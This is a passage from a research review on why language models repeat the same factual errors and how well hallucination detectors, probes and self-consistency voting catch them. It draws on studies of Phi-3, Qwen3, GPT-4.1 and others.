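Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, tested a different kind of agreement on three sizes of Phi-3, a family of models from Microsoft. Their detector, ConFactCheck, picks out the names, dates and numbers in an answer and turns each into a question for the model. In their example, a text lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2006. When the model answers a separate question about the years, it gives 2022 instead of 2006, and the detector flags the mismatch. If the answers match, the detector then checks whether the model's probabilities were spread evenly over its top five tokens, which would suggest a guess. A consistent error would probably pass both checks if the model repeated it when answering the new question.

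The researchers conclude that detectors performed similarly at every model size. They measure performance by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR). Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. Unlike AUROC, AUC-PR depends on how common errors are. Random guessing gives a score about equal to the model's error rate, so the table shows that rate in brackets.

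| Phi-3 size (billions) | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | WebQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 0.69 (0.65) | 0.74 (0.69) | 0.63 (0.49) |
| 7 | 0.73 (0.58) | 0.74 (0.60) | 0.62 (0.46) |
| 13 | 0.71 (0.54) | 0.76 (0.64) | 0.65 (0.50) |

The detector's lead over random guessing grew from 0.04 with the smallest model to 0.15 with the middle one on Natural Questions, and from 0.05 to 0.14 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. It barely changed on WebQA, a set of simple factual questions. On all three sets, the lead was about the same for the two larger models. This is mild evidence against the idea that detection gets harder with size, but the models span only a small range of sizes and the results combine all errors.

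The grading also adds some noise. In one case, a model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it was built in 1952, when it was actually built between 1871 and 1888. The grader marked the answer correct because it named the right building, so when ConFactCheck flagged the false date, the test counted this as a mistake by the detector.

#### A probe sweep on supplied errors

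*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) has the broadest comparison of sizes, covering 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Lee, Seo and Lim had each model read true and false responses from TruthfulQA and two datasets of conversations, then trained linear probes on the activations at the last token. The table shows results for some of these models, using the probe on each model's best single layer.

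| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.912 | 0.948 | 0.942 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.949 | 0.963 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.959 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.970 | 0.953 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.969 |

Lee and colleagues describe the rise with size as monotonic. This is nearly true, but scores for both families drop slightly at the largest size on HaluEval-Dialogue. The improvement is clearest on TruthfulQA. Response length does not explain the probes' success, since a detector that used only length scored between 0.51 and 0.61.

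These results show that larger models' activations distinguish true statements from false ones more clearly, as we would expect if larger models have learned more facts. They don't show whether larger models' own errors are easier to detect. On TruthfulQA, a larger model may represent most of the supplied misconceptions as false and still repeat a few of them every time it answers the relevant questions. Those few are the consistent errors, but they would hardly affect an average over thousands of responses.

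Lee and colleagues restrict their conclusions to supplied responses, and a small pilot shows why. They found the direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations that separates the average true response from the average false one in the dataset, and used it to classify 817 answers the model had written itself. The AUROC was 0.48, no better than guessing, and the direction that separated the model's own right and wrong answers was almost perpendicular to the original one. For the base version of the same model, the single direction scored about 0.82 on supplied responses, so the drop is large, though it comes from one model and one dataset. A full probe scored 0.94 on the supplied responses, but comparing against that score exaggerates the drop because a probe uses much more than one direction.

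Testing detectors on supplied responses can also change which ones look good. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Lee and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.53 for a likelihood score, 0.66 for P(True) and 0.95 for a probe. A likelihood score reflects how likely the model would be to write a text, so it helps little when someone else wrote both the true and the false versions.

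A sweep could combine the advantages of both kinds of test material. Researchers could sample each model repeatedly on the dataset's questions and keep only the supplied false answers that the model itself gives every time. The material would still come from a common pool, but every error would be one that model makes consistently.

### Do errors snowball faster in bigger models?

*Reliability Scales Inversely* makes the strongest claim that errors become a worse problem as models get larger. According to its subtitle, hallucinations "snowball faster in bigger language models". It studies long answers, such as biographies, in which one false claim can lead to others. Claude, with access to web search, split each answer into claims and marked them as supported or unsupported. A statistical model estimated how the rate of unsupported claims changed between the beginning and end of an answer.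 The table shows the results for Qwen3 on biographies. The rates at the end are calculated from the rates at the start and the relative rise.

| Qwen3 size (billions) | Unsupported at the start | Unsupported at the end | Relative rise | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 97% | 99% | 2% | 0.72 |
| 1.7 | 90% | 95% | 6% | 0.82 |
| 4 | 67% | 92% | 39% | 1.78 |
| 8 | 42% | 69% | 63% | 1.12 |
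| 14 | 16% | 36% | 127% | 1.09 |
| 32 | 14% | 45% | 230% | 1.65 |

The paper's headline figure, a growth in "degradation" of up to 39 times, compares the relative rise in the rate of unsupported claims at 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. This comparison is misleading because when 90% of claims are already unsupported at the start, the rate can increase by only about 11% before it reaches 100%. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of unsupported to supported claims, have no such ceiling. Measured in log-odds, the rise is twice as large at 32 billion parameters as at 1.7 billion, but it is largest at 4 billion. On a set of broader questions, LongFact++, the rise grows from 0.40 to 1.14 across the full range of model sizes, but it declines between 4 and 14 billion parameters. Larger models' answers seem to deteriorate somewhat more as they go on, though irregularly, and they still contain far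 fewer unsupported claims at the end than the smallest models' answers.

#### From one false claim to the next

The paper also measures how an unsupported claim affects the next one. It uses answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims, to limit the influence of topics the model knows nothing about. In Qwen3-0.6B's answers, the next claim was unsupported 80% of the time after an unsupported claim and 74% of the time after a supported one, a ratio of 1.08. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 50% and 29%, a ratio of 1.71.

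This ratio also has a ceiling. If 74% of claims that follow a supported one are unsupported, the ratio cannot exceed 1.35. Comparing odds instead of probabilities gives ratios of about 1.4, 2.3, 2.3 and 2.4 for the models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Snowballing is therefore weaker in the smallest model but barely changes across the other three.

The paper tests whether one false claim causes the next by altering the token probabilities between two consecutive unsupported claims, guided by a larger model. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second unsupported claims. But the experiment included only answers whose next claim was unsupported, so even a random change to the text would have produced some supported claims. With Qwen3-8B, the intervention prevented 33% to 39%, while in that model's mixed answers, half of the claims after an unsupported one were supported without any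 intervention. A random change may produce supported claims less often than that in the selected cases, but the experiment did not include one for comparison.

The evidence for a similar intervention on the rest of an answer is more convincing. It cut the rate of unsupported claims by 35% to 74%, while the opposite adjustment helped little or not at all for the Qwen3 and OLMo models. The paper picked the best setting for each model afterwards, so these reductions are upper estimates.

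#### Can a detector see the snowball?

A model's uncertainty about the next token jumps at the first unsupported claim, then halves within a token. Qwen3-8B's entropy averaged 0.57 just before the claim, reached 1.39 at the claim's first token and settled at 0.63. The peak was more than double the earlier level at all four model sizes tested, up to 8 billion parameters. A detector that looks for peaks could therefore pick up the jump even in the largest of the four, while one that averages over the whole answer might miss it. However, the paper compares the peak only with the five tokens before it, not with the beginnings of true claims. Names and dates are usually harder to predict than the words around them, so some of the peak may occur at the start of any factual claim, true or not.

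The paper also computes semantic entropy for each unsupported claim by sorting 25 other answers to the same prompt according to whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. Between the 0.6-billion-parameter model and the 8-billion one, average entropy fell from 0.37 to 0.26 for the first unsupported claim in a run, and from 0.26 to 0.17 for the unsupported claims that followed. Semantic entropy was thus a weaker sign of error in the larger model's unsupported claims, as the hypothesis predicts. But the paper doesn't report entropy for supported claims, which may have fallen just as much, and an AUROC can't be calculated without those figures.

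Low entropy here doesn't necessarily indicate a consistent error, either. The entropy is zero if all 25 other answers repeat a claim, but also if none of them mentions it, because they then all count as neither supporting nor contradicting it. A false detail that appeared only once can therefore get the same score as one that the model gives every time. This could explain some of the low scores for claims later in a run, if those claims tend to be incidental details.

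The paper does report AUROCs by size for another detector, which compares a model's token probabilities with those of the larger Qwen3-14B. It separated unsupported from supported text with an AUROC of 0.68 for the smallest model and 0.71 for the other three. So with a larger model as a reference, unsupported claims were no harder to detect in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 0.6-billion-parameter one.

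## What makes errors consistent: training data, post-training or reasoning?

Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in more than size. Developers may train them on more text or post-train them differently, and some models write out reasoning before they answer. Any of these differences could make a model repeat its mistakes. To separate their effects from the effect of size, researchers have to change one while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Recent experiments do this for all three, but only the experiment on reasoning directly measures how often wrong final answers repeat.

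### Falsehoods in the training data

Before post-training, how consistently a model repeats an error depends on how many of the texts it learned from are false and whether they agree with each other. The model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and it does best if its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Suppose 90% of the texts that answer a question give the same false answer and 10% give the true one. A model that matches these frequencies gives the false answer with probability 0.9 at temperature 1 and 0.99 at temperature 0.5. At the lower temperature, all fifteen samples would give the false answer 83% of the time. If the false texts instead divide evenly among nine different answers, each of those is only as likely as the true one, and the samples will vary.

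*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has a high likelihood in the training data. Other errors occur because a model has not learned its data well enough, as when GPT-3 gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643. As models grow and predict text better, such errors should become rarer, but imitative falsehoods should become more common.

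*TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods* tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. Truthful answers fell from 37% for a 350-million-parameter GPT-3 to 20% for the 175-billion-parameter version. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest model answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, so the form of the questions did not cause the decline. Paraphrasing the questions made little difference to the scores.

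Much of the fall in truthfulness came from larger models attempting more questions. Lin and colleagues counted evasive or irrelevant answers as truthful, and these made up 23% of the smallest model's output but only 2% of the largest model's. Among informative answers, about 20% were true for the smallest model and 19% for the largest. But truthfulness also fell with size on a multiple-choice version, where models couldn't evade the question.

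The trend no longer holds for models in general. The paper's appendix reports that truthfulness rose again at the largest sizes of three newer model families, including one from Anthropic. Anthropic's models still became less truthful with size before extra training to be helpful, honest and harmless, so post-training reversed the trend for them. As noted earlier, accuracy on TruthfulQA also more than tripled from the smallest to the largest of the more recent Qwen3 models. The questions have been public since 2021, so they may be in newer models' training data.

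Common misconceptions probably don't explain most consistent errors on ordinary factual questions either. Models trained on similar web text should share such errors, but only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors recurred in Llama-3.1-70B. Falsehoods common in one developer's data but rare in another's could still explain some of the errors that didn't recur.

#### One false rule or ten

In one experiment in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models with 3.5 million parameters on mathematics problems, half with correct solutions and half with false ones. For each type of problem, the false solutions either all followed the same wrong rule or each followed one picked at random from several. A wrong rule might expand *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c*.

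The experiment used two measures. Pair accuracy is how often the model gives a correct solution a higher average log-probability per token than one false solution. The aggregate share compares the correct solution with all the false ones that the rules could produce:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

When there are several false rules, comparing the correct solution with each one separately gives a different result from comparing it with all of them combined. With ten false rules, a model that merely matches the training frequencies assigns the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each false one 0.05. The correct solution is ten times as likely as any single false one, but half of the model's answers would still be false. That share stays the same however many false rules there are.

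| Number of false rules | Pair accuracy | Aggregate share of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

Krestnikov originally took the jump in pair accuracy from 47% to 79% as evidence that models favour the correct rule because it describes the data more compactly. Krestnikov has since withdrawn that claim, because the aggregate share barely moved between one rule and two, and now attributes the jump to the false solutions splitting probability among themselves. The later fall in the share is partly an artefact, because very small models give some probability to false solutions they have never seen, and the measure counts more of these when there are more rules.

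How the false probability is divided among answers still matters for consistent errors. If a model gives the correct answer half the time and each of ten false answers 5% of the time, majority voting removes its errors. If a single false answer gets all the false probability, the vote is equally likely to go either way, and a slight majority of false texts would make the false answer win. When 60% of the solutions were false and all of those followed one false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When 80% were false, it did so in 90%.

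Larger models in the same study help separate the effect of data from that of size. As models grew from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share stayed at 49–51% when the false solutions followed one rule and at 54–57% when the errors were random. This sevenfold increase in size changed each share by less than the difference between the two.

In a further condition, the errors varied, but a digit visible in the problem determined which false answer appeared. The correct solution's share of the probability fell to between 43% and 45%, but it was still more probable than the particular false answer used in training. A model can therefore give most of its probability to false answers without having a consistent error.

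Models do not always give a single false rule as much probability as the correct one. In one series of experiments, the correct solution still received 56% to 63% of the probability when the false rule corrupted only the first multiplication. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception. The results concern probabilities in very small models, not repeated answers from chat assistants. But they show how a model can learn a consistent false rule without being generally biased towards falsehood, and why adding parameters may not correct it.

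### Post-training

Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Next-token prediction pushes a model to match the frequencies in its training data, whereas reinforcement learning pushes it towards whichever answer has the highest expected score.

Suppose a model can't tell 100 questions apart. Answer A is correct for 60 of them and answer B for the other 40. If the model gives A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, it will be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always gives A, it will be right 60% of the time, so a reward for correct answers pushes it towards always giving A.

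This training leaves the greedy answer wrong on the same 40 questions but turns those errors from inconsistent to consistent. Before it, all fifteen samples at temperature 0.5 would repeat A only about 0.4% of the time, and afterwards they always would. Real training may stop well short of this extreme, for example because many methods penalise large departures from the original model.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) points out another problem with rewarding only correct answers. A confident wrong guess earns the same as declining to answer, so nothing discourages it. The paper proposes also rewarding correct answers that agree with the model's other samples and wrong answers that disagree with them. If this works, the remaining errors should be easier to detect with semantic entropy.

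#### Lost calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is an early source for the concern that post-training damages calibration. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a type of post-training that scores a model's answers based on which answers people prefer. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites the GPT-4 report and Kadavath and colleagues for the finding that this training can "collapse" the range of a model's answers.

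*Mapping from Meaning* also compares the base version of Llama 2, which had no post-training, with the chat version. Changes in wording accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. Post-training may therefore make some errors consistent for one wording of a question but not for another.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests calibration in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, grouping answers by meaning rather than exact wording. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first, and size made no significant difference. This is evidence against size as the cause of consistent errors. When a calibrated model gives the same answer in 98% of its samples, that answer should be right about 98% of the time, so errors should be rare among the answers it gives consistently, whatever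 its size.

The paper finds that post-training can break this calibration and make models overconfident, as its theory predicts for training that maximises a reward. This fits the earlier finding that instruction-tuned Mistral-7B was more certain of its false answers. Differences in post-training could therefore partly explain any difference in the number of consistent errors between post-trained models of different sizes.

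#### Fewer lines of reasoning

In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined how reinforcement learning changes the steps a model takes. They first trained base versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on solutions written by a more capable model, a process called distillation. They then trained the distilled models further with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer. Comparing each model before and after this last stage keeps its size fixed.

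For test material, the researchers collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME problems from several advanced models. They divided the solutions into steps and grouped steps with the same meaning, which showed where the solutions diverged. At 200 of these points, they had each model write 128 continuations and grouped the continuations by meaning too.

| Change after reinforcement learning | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
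|---|---|---|
| Share of continuations in the largest group | +3.3 percentage points | +7.0 percentage points |
| Entropy over meanings | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Number of different continuations | −2.25 | −7.97 |

The models explored fewer ideas and worded them in fewer ways. In a separate test, Saha and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to pairs of possible next steps. In all four model families tested, models trained with reinforcement learning had stronger preferences between steps with different meanings than distilled models did.

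A maze experiment suggests that the models also lost valid alternatives. Qwen3-8B solved 7.6% of the mazes before reinforcement learning and 13.0% after it. When the researchers blocked moves into walls, the earlier version solved 62.6% and the later one 39.2%. The later version had learned to avoid many illegal moves but was less likely to explore different legal routes.

Reinforcement learning also made models backtrack from dead ends more often, and in mathematics they more often reached the correct answer after the researchers inserted an irrelevant step. The same training can therefore prevent some errors and make the remaining answers less varied. The mathematical tests began from correct solutions and measured the next steps, so they don't show whether wrong final answers became more alike.

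### Reasoning on and off

Althoubi measured wrong final answers directly, using Qwen3's option to turn reasoning on or off without changing the model's weights. The study ran the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes and added four models from other families. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode tested, at a temperature of 0.6, giving 74,944 samples, half of them from Qwen3.

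The table shows the Qwen3 results. The collision index is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. "Mostly wrong" is the share of problems on which fewer than half of the usable samples were correct. MATH-500, AIME and AMC (another mathematics competition) have open-ended answers, while GPQA-Diamond has four options per question and MMLU-Pro has ten.

| Test set | Size (billions) | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on |
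|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32 | 0.297 | 0.487 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME | 8 | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AIME | 32 | 0.096 | 0.193 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC | 8 | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC | 32 | 0.163 | 0.594 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8 | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32 | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
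| MMLU-Pro | 8 | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32 | 0.590 | 0.771 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. In the nine matched comparisons, which use only problems with at least two wrong samples in both modes, the median increase was 0.124.

If reasoning had no effect and the ten comparisons were independent, the probability that all ten would show an increase would be about one in a thousand. They aren't fully independent, because they involve only two models and the same five test sets. The 95% interval excluded zero in only six of the ten original comparisons and three of the nine matched ones, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single result.

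The larger Qwen3 model had a lower collision index than the smaller one on all five test sets without reasoning, and on three of them with reasoning. The two models' averages cover different problems, so this doesn't prove that size makes wrong answers more varied. But it gives little support to the idea that size alone makes them more alike.

#### More alike but fewer

With reasoning, the share of problems that were mostly wrong fell in every comparison, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. Multiplying the collision index by the number of problems with at least two wrong samples gives a rough estimate of the expected number of problems on which two randomly chosen wrong answers match. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this number falls from 44 to 13 on MATH-500 and from 88 to 77 on GPQA-Diamond. It falls in all nine comparisons for which Althoubi gives the counts. Reasoning therefore makes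 the remaining errors more alike, but matching errors still become less common overall.

The index can even rise without the model repeating any wrong answer more often. Suppose six of eight samples on a problem are wrong. Two give the same answer because of a misreading, and four give different answers because of arithmetic slips. The collision index is 2/30, or 0.07. If reasoning fixes the four slips but not the misreading, the index rises to 1, although the model still gives the repeated answer only twice. Matching the problems doesn't remove this effect, because it happens within a problem.

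It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from writing out the steps. Qwen3's two modes use the same weights, but its developers may have trained them differently. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, base models, which have had no post-training, became underconfident when they reasoned before answering, meaning they were right more often than the agreement among their answers suggested. This is nearly the opposite of what we might expect from Althoubi's results. The combination of reasoning and post-training may matter more than either alone.

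#### Effects on voting and detection

Majority voting should help less when a model's errors are more similar across samples, and an earlier version of Althoubi's paper claimed a large effect. On MATH-500, voting among eight samples instead of using one raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points for models without reasoning but by only 1.1 points for models with it. Althoubi withdrew the claim because the reasoning models were already close to perfect and had little room to improve. Voting reduced the error rate by about a quarter in both groups.

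A narrower test included only problems where at least one sample but fewer than half were correct. The most common answer was correct on 9.8% of these problems for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. A lower rate for reasoning models is what we would expect if reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, but there were few such problems and the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10).

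Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers with higher confidence. Seven weighting methods, eight models and five test sets gave 280 combinations, and none significantly beat an ordinary majority vote after correction for multiple comparisons. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the majority vote 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. Because they rarely differed, the individual comparisons had little statistical power to detect small improvements.

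One possible reason is that the probability of the final answer means something different after a long chain of reasoning. Althoubi combined six confidence signals to predict whether an answer was correct. For Qwen3-8B, a higher probability for the answer tokens raised the predicted chance of a correct answer with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on. The model may already have settled on an answer while reasoning, so a high probability may show only how firmly it had settled. The evidence is limited, because this reversal didn't occur in the larger model and the weight given to answer probability depends on the other five signals.

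Agreement also became a slightly worse detector of errors with reasoning turned on. When Althoubi pooled the four test sets other than MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.805 for the smaller Qwen3 model and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the larger one. When measured on each test set separately, AUROC fell on only three of the five, including MATH-500.

### Why longer reasoning can still go with more varied errors

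Hägele and colleagues found more varied errors when models reasoned for longer. This may not contradict Althoubi, who compared reasoning with no reasoning rather than long reasoning with short. Turning reasoning on could make wrong answers more alike on average, even if the problems that require the longest reasoning still produce the most varied errors.

The measures also differ, because error-incoherence includes variation between right and wrong answers, while the collision index ignores right answers. Suppose a model answers a hard problem eight times. Without reasoning, it gives eight different wrong answers. With long reasoning, it gives the right answer four times and the same wrong answer four times, so its collision index rises from 0 to 1. On another problem, it reasons only briefly and gives the same wrong answer all eight times. With reasoning, its error-incoherence in the Brier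 form is 0.5 on the first problem and 0 on the second. The model would show both the increase in matching errors that Althoubi found and the link between reasoning length and variation that Hägele and colleagues found.

Althoubi discusses a third comparison, from Ghosal and colleagues' *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025). The models' answers varied very little at their normal stopping point, but became more varied and less accurate when they forced the models to continue past it. Forcing a model to continue differs from giving it a larger budget, which slightly reduced error-incoherence for most models in Hägele and colleagues' tests.

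Althoubi's released records include the length and graded answer of every sample. Researchers could use them to test whether wrong answers themselves become more varied as reasoning gets longer, by comparing the collision index for long and short attempts at the same problem.

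## How far can a model's agreement with itself be trusted?

Someone who samples a model several times can use the agreement between samples to decide whether to accept an answer, withhold it, or pass the question on to a person or another model. This assumes that answers with high agreement are rarely wrong, but how often they are wrong depends heavily on the model and the questions. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong almost half the time when at least 80% of its samples agreed. On law school admission questions, at most about 1% of GPT-5's unanimous answers were wrong.

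### Fifty samples per question

The 53 participants in Ding's study tested three tiers of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (nano, mini and the full model) on GPQA Diamond and AIME, drawing 265,000 samples in all. Each entry is one participant's fifty samples for one question, and it counts as right if the most common answer is right.

Ding measures how well agreement predicts correctness with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. Agreement therefore predicted correctness to some extent in all twelve, but less well on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38) than on AIME (0.31 to 0.59).

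Each participant compared two conditions on the same questions. The table shows the GPQA results, with the last column calculated from the other three. With GPT-4.1, for example, 0.77 × 0.48 = 37% of entries were wrong with high agreement, and 52% were wrong in total, so 71% of the errors had high agreement.

| Comparison | Condition | Entries right | Entries with agreement of at least 0.8 | Share of those that were wrong | Share of all errors with agreement of at least 0.8 |
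|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano and mini | Nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| | Mini | 51% | 67% | 43% | 59% |
| Two prompts | Mini, plain prompt | 52% | 59% | 39% | 48% |
| | Mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% | 39% |
| Mini and GPT-4.1 | Mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 46% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 71% |

In both comparisons between tiers, the higher tier had a larger share of high-agreement errors, as the hypothesis predicts. But the risk that a high-agreement answer was wrong fell from 50% to 43% between nano and mini, because mini was also right more often, and rose from 36% to 48% between mini and GPT-4.1, which was no more accurate. Mini's share of high-agreement errors varied from 46% to 59% with the plain prompt, so differences of about ten points may come from the participants and their questions.

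Complete agreement was not much more reliable. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. All fifty of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 227 of its 450 GPQA entries, but only 59% of those entries were right. For mini with the plain prompt, 74% of 445 unanimous entries were right. By my calculation, all fifty samples gave the same wrong answer in about 40% of GPT-4.1's errors and 18% of mini's.

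#### Why was accuracy so low?

The risk that a high-agreement answer is wrong also depends on the model's overall accuracy. If GPT-4.1 had been right on 80% of the questions, with the same shares of right and wrong answers reaching high agreement (83% and 71%), that risk would have been about 18% instead of 48%. The 48% therefore reflects the difficulty of the test as much as how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones.

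Ding doesn't explain the low accuracy. The plain prompts probably contributed, since telling mini to reason step by step raised the accuracy of its individual samples by 6.7 percentage points. Ding also counted an answer as wrong if the marking program could not read it, and suspects that a minority of the questions are ambiguous or have a faulty answer key. Poorly written student prompts are a less likely cause, because GPT-4.1 and mini were again each right on 48% of questions in a small rerun with one fixed prompt.

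The rerun also addresses the participants' failure to record which version of each model they used. Ding logged the versions and drew 20 samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 81% of the questions and mini on 63%, similar to the main study. GPT-4.1's agreement was again less closely related to correctness than mini's, but with so few questions this difference could be due to chance. Ding calls GPT-4.1 a frontier model, although the logged version dates from April 2025 and is not a reasoning model.

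#### Agreement on a letter

On a multiple-choice test, a model may keep choosing the same letter partly because of the option's position. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions by drawing fifty samples with the options in their original order and fifty in each of two shuffled orders. The content of the most common answer stayed the same across orders for only 35% of questions with mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained.

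Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. With 48 questions, the margins of error are wide. Still, 29% is barely above chance, so mini's agreement with itself in the original order probably overstates how firmly it favours any one answer.

### How much agreement follows from a fixed preference?

Wrong samples may agree simply because the model gives one wrong answer a high probability and each sample is drawn independently from the same probabilities. Zhang and colleagues use a four-step method to estimate how much of the agreement in Ding's data this can explain.

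1. Set aside one entry whose most common answer is wrong.
2. Use the other entries for the same question, model and prompt type to estimate how often the model gives the right answer and each of the wrong ones.
3. Simulate many sets of fifty independent samples with those probabilities, and keep the sets in which a wrong answer comes first.
4. Compare the agreement in these simulated sets with the agreement in the real wrong entries.

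The result is the share of the agreement that a fixed preference reproduces:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{average agreement in simulated wrong entries}}{\text{average agreement in real wrong entries}}$$

When GPT-4.1 was wrong on GPQA, its average agreement with itself was about 0.87. The fixed-preference simulation gave about 0.79, which reproduced 91.5% of that agreement. A simpler simulation, which spread the wrong samples evenly over the wrong options, gave about 0.4. Across the GPT-4.1 tiers and prompts, the fixed-preference simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME.

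The unexplained part could come from differences between participants. For example, suppose that on one question, half of the participants' prompts always lead to wrong answer X and the other half to wrong answer Y. Every real entry then has an agreement of 1. A simulation based on the pooled entries splits its samples evenly between X and Y, so its average agreement is only about 0.56. Coverage is then 56%, even though the answer to each prompt never varies.

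Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with a second simulation that let preferences differ from entry to entry. On AIME, it produced 1.4 to 2.1 times as much agreement as the real entries showed. Differences between entries could therefore explain the whole gap, though the simulation overshot by too much to closely describe what happened.

#### Model family or protocol?

The researchers also collected new samples from two Qwen3.5 models, one Qwen3.8 model and two Gemma 4 models, all with public weights. They used one prompt and drew four batches of 32 samples for each question. Coverage was between 100% and 106% in all ten combinations of model and question set. It exceeded 100% because the researchers estimated each preference from only three batches. In a separate simulation, this estimation error alone produced almost exactly the same excess.

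Some agreement thus remained unexplained for GPT-4.1, but none did for the open models. However, all the GPT-4.1 data came from participants using their own prompts, while all the open-model data came from a fixed prompt, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate the effect of the model family from that of the protocol.

The protocol seems the more likely explanation. When a model receives the same prompt in separate requests, it draws each answer from the same probabilities, so the samples are almost guaranteed to be independent. We should then expect coverage near 100% from any model. Several batches from GPT-4.1 with one fixed prompt would settle the question.

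If so, drawing more samples with the same prompt measures more precisely how often a model gives each answer, but adds no evidence that the most common answer is right. Changing the prompt can reveal more. Zhang and colleagues paired entries in which different participants had asked mini the same GPQA question. The most common answer differed in 40% of the pairs, and in 17% even when the first participant's samples had an agreement of at least 0.98.

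#### Agreement on wrong answers in newer models

The table shows each model's average agreement with itself when it is wrong on GPQA with plain prompts, calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Samples right | Average agreement when the most common answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 39% | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49% | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 40% | 0.67 |
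| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 49% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion parameters | 42% | 0.58 |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 46% | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 47% | 0.93 |

Agreement on wrong answers rises with tier in the GPT-4.1 family but is the same for two Qwen3.5 models that differ more than thirteenfold in size. The gap between Qwen and Gemma is larger than any gap within a family. The open models were sampled at a lower temperature (0.7 instead of 1), which should, if anything, have raised Qwen's figures. A developer's training methods may therefore matter more here than model size, which fits the earlier evidence on post-training.

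### Models that make few errors

Tasks that a model nearly always gets right are more relevant to users of the best models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The main test had 77 questions and became public after the models' training data ended. Each model answered every question five times.

Ku reports that the leading models' few errors recurred identically in all five samples. The six leading models made only 17 errors in their first answers, ranging from one for DeepSeek-R1 to five each for Claude Opus 4 and QwQ-32B. The claim can't be true of all 17, because majority voting corrected five of them, and it can't correct an error that appears in all five samples.

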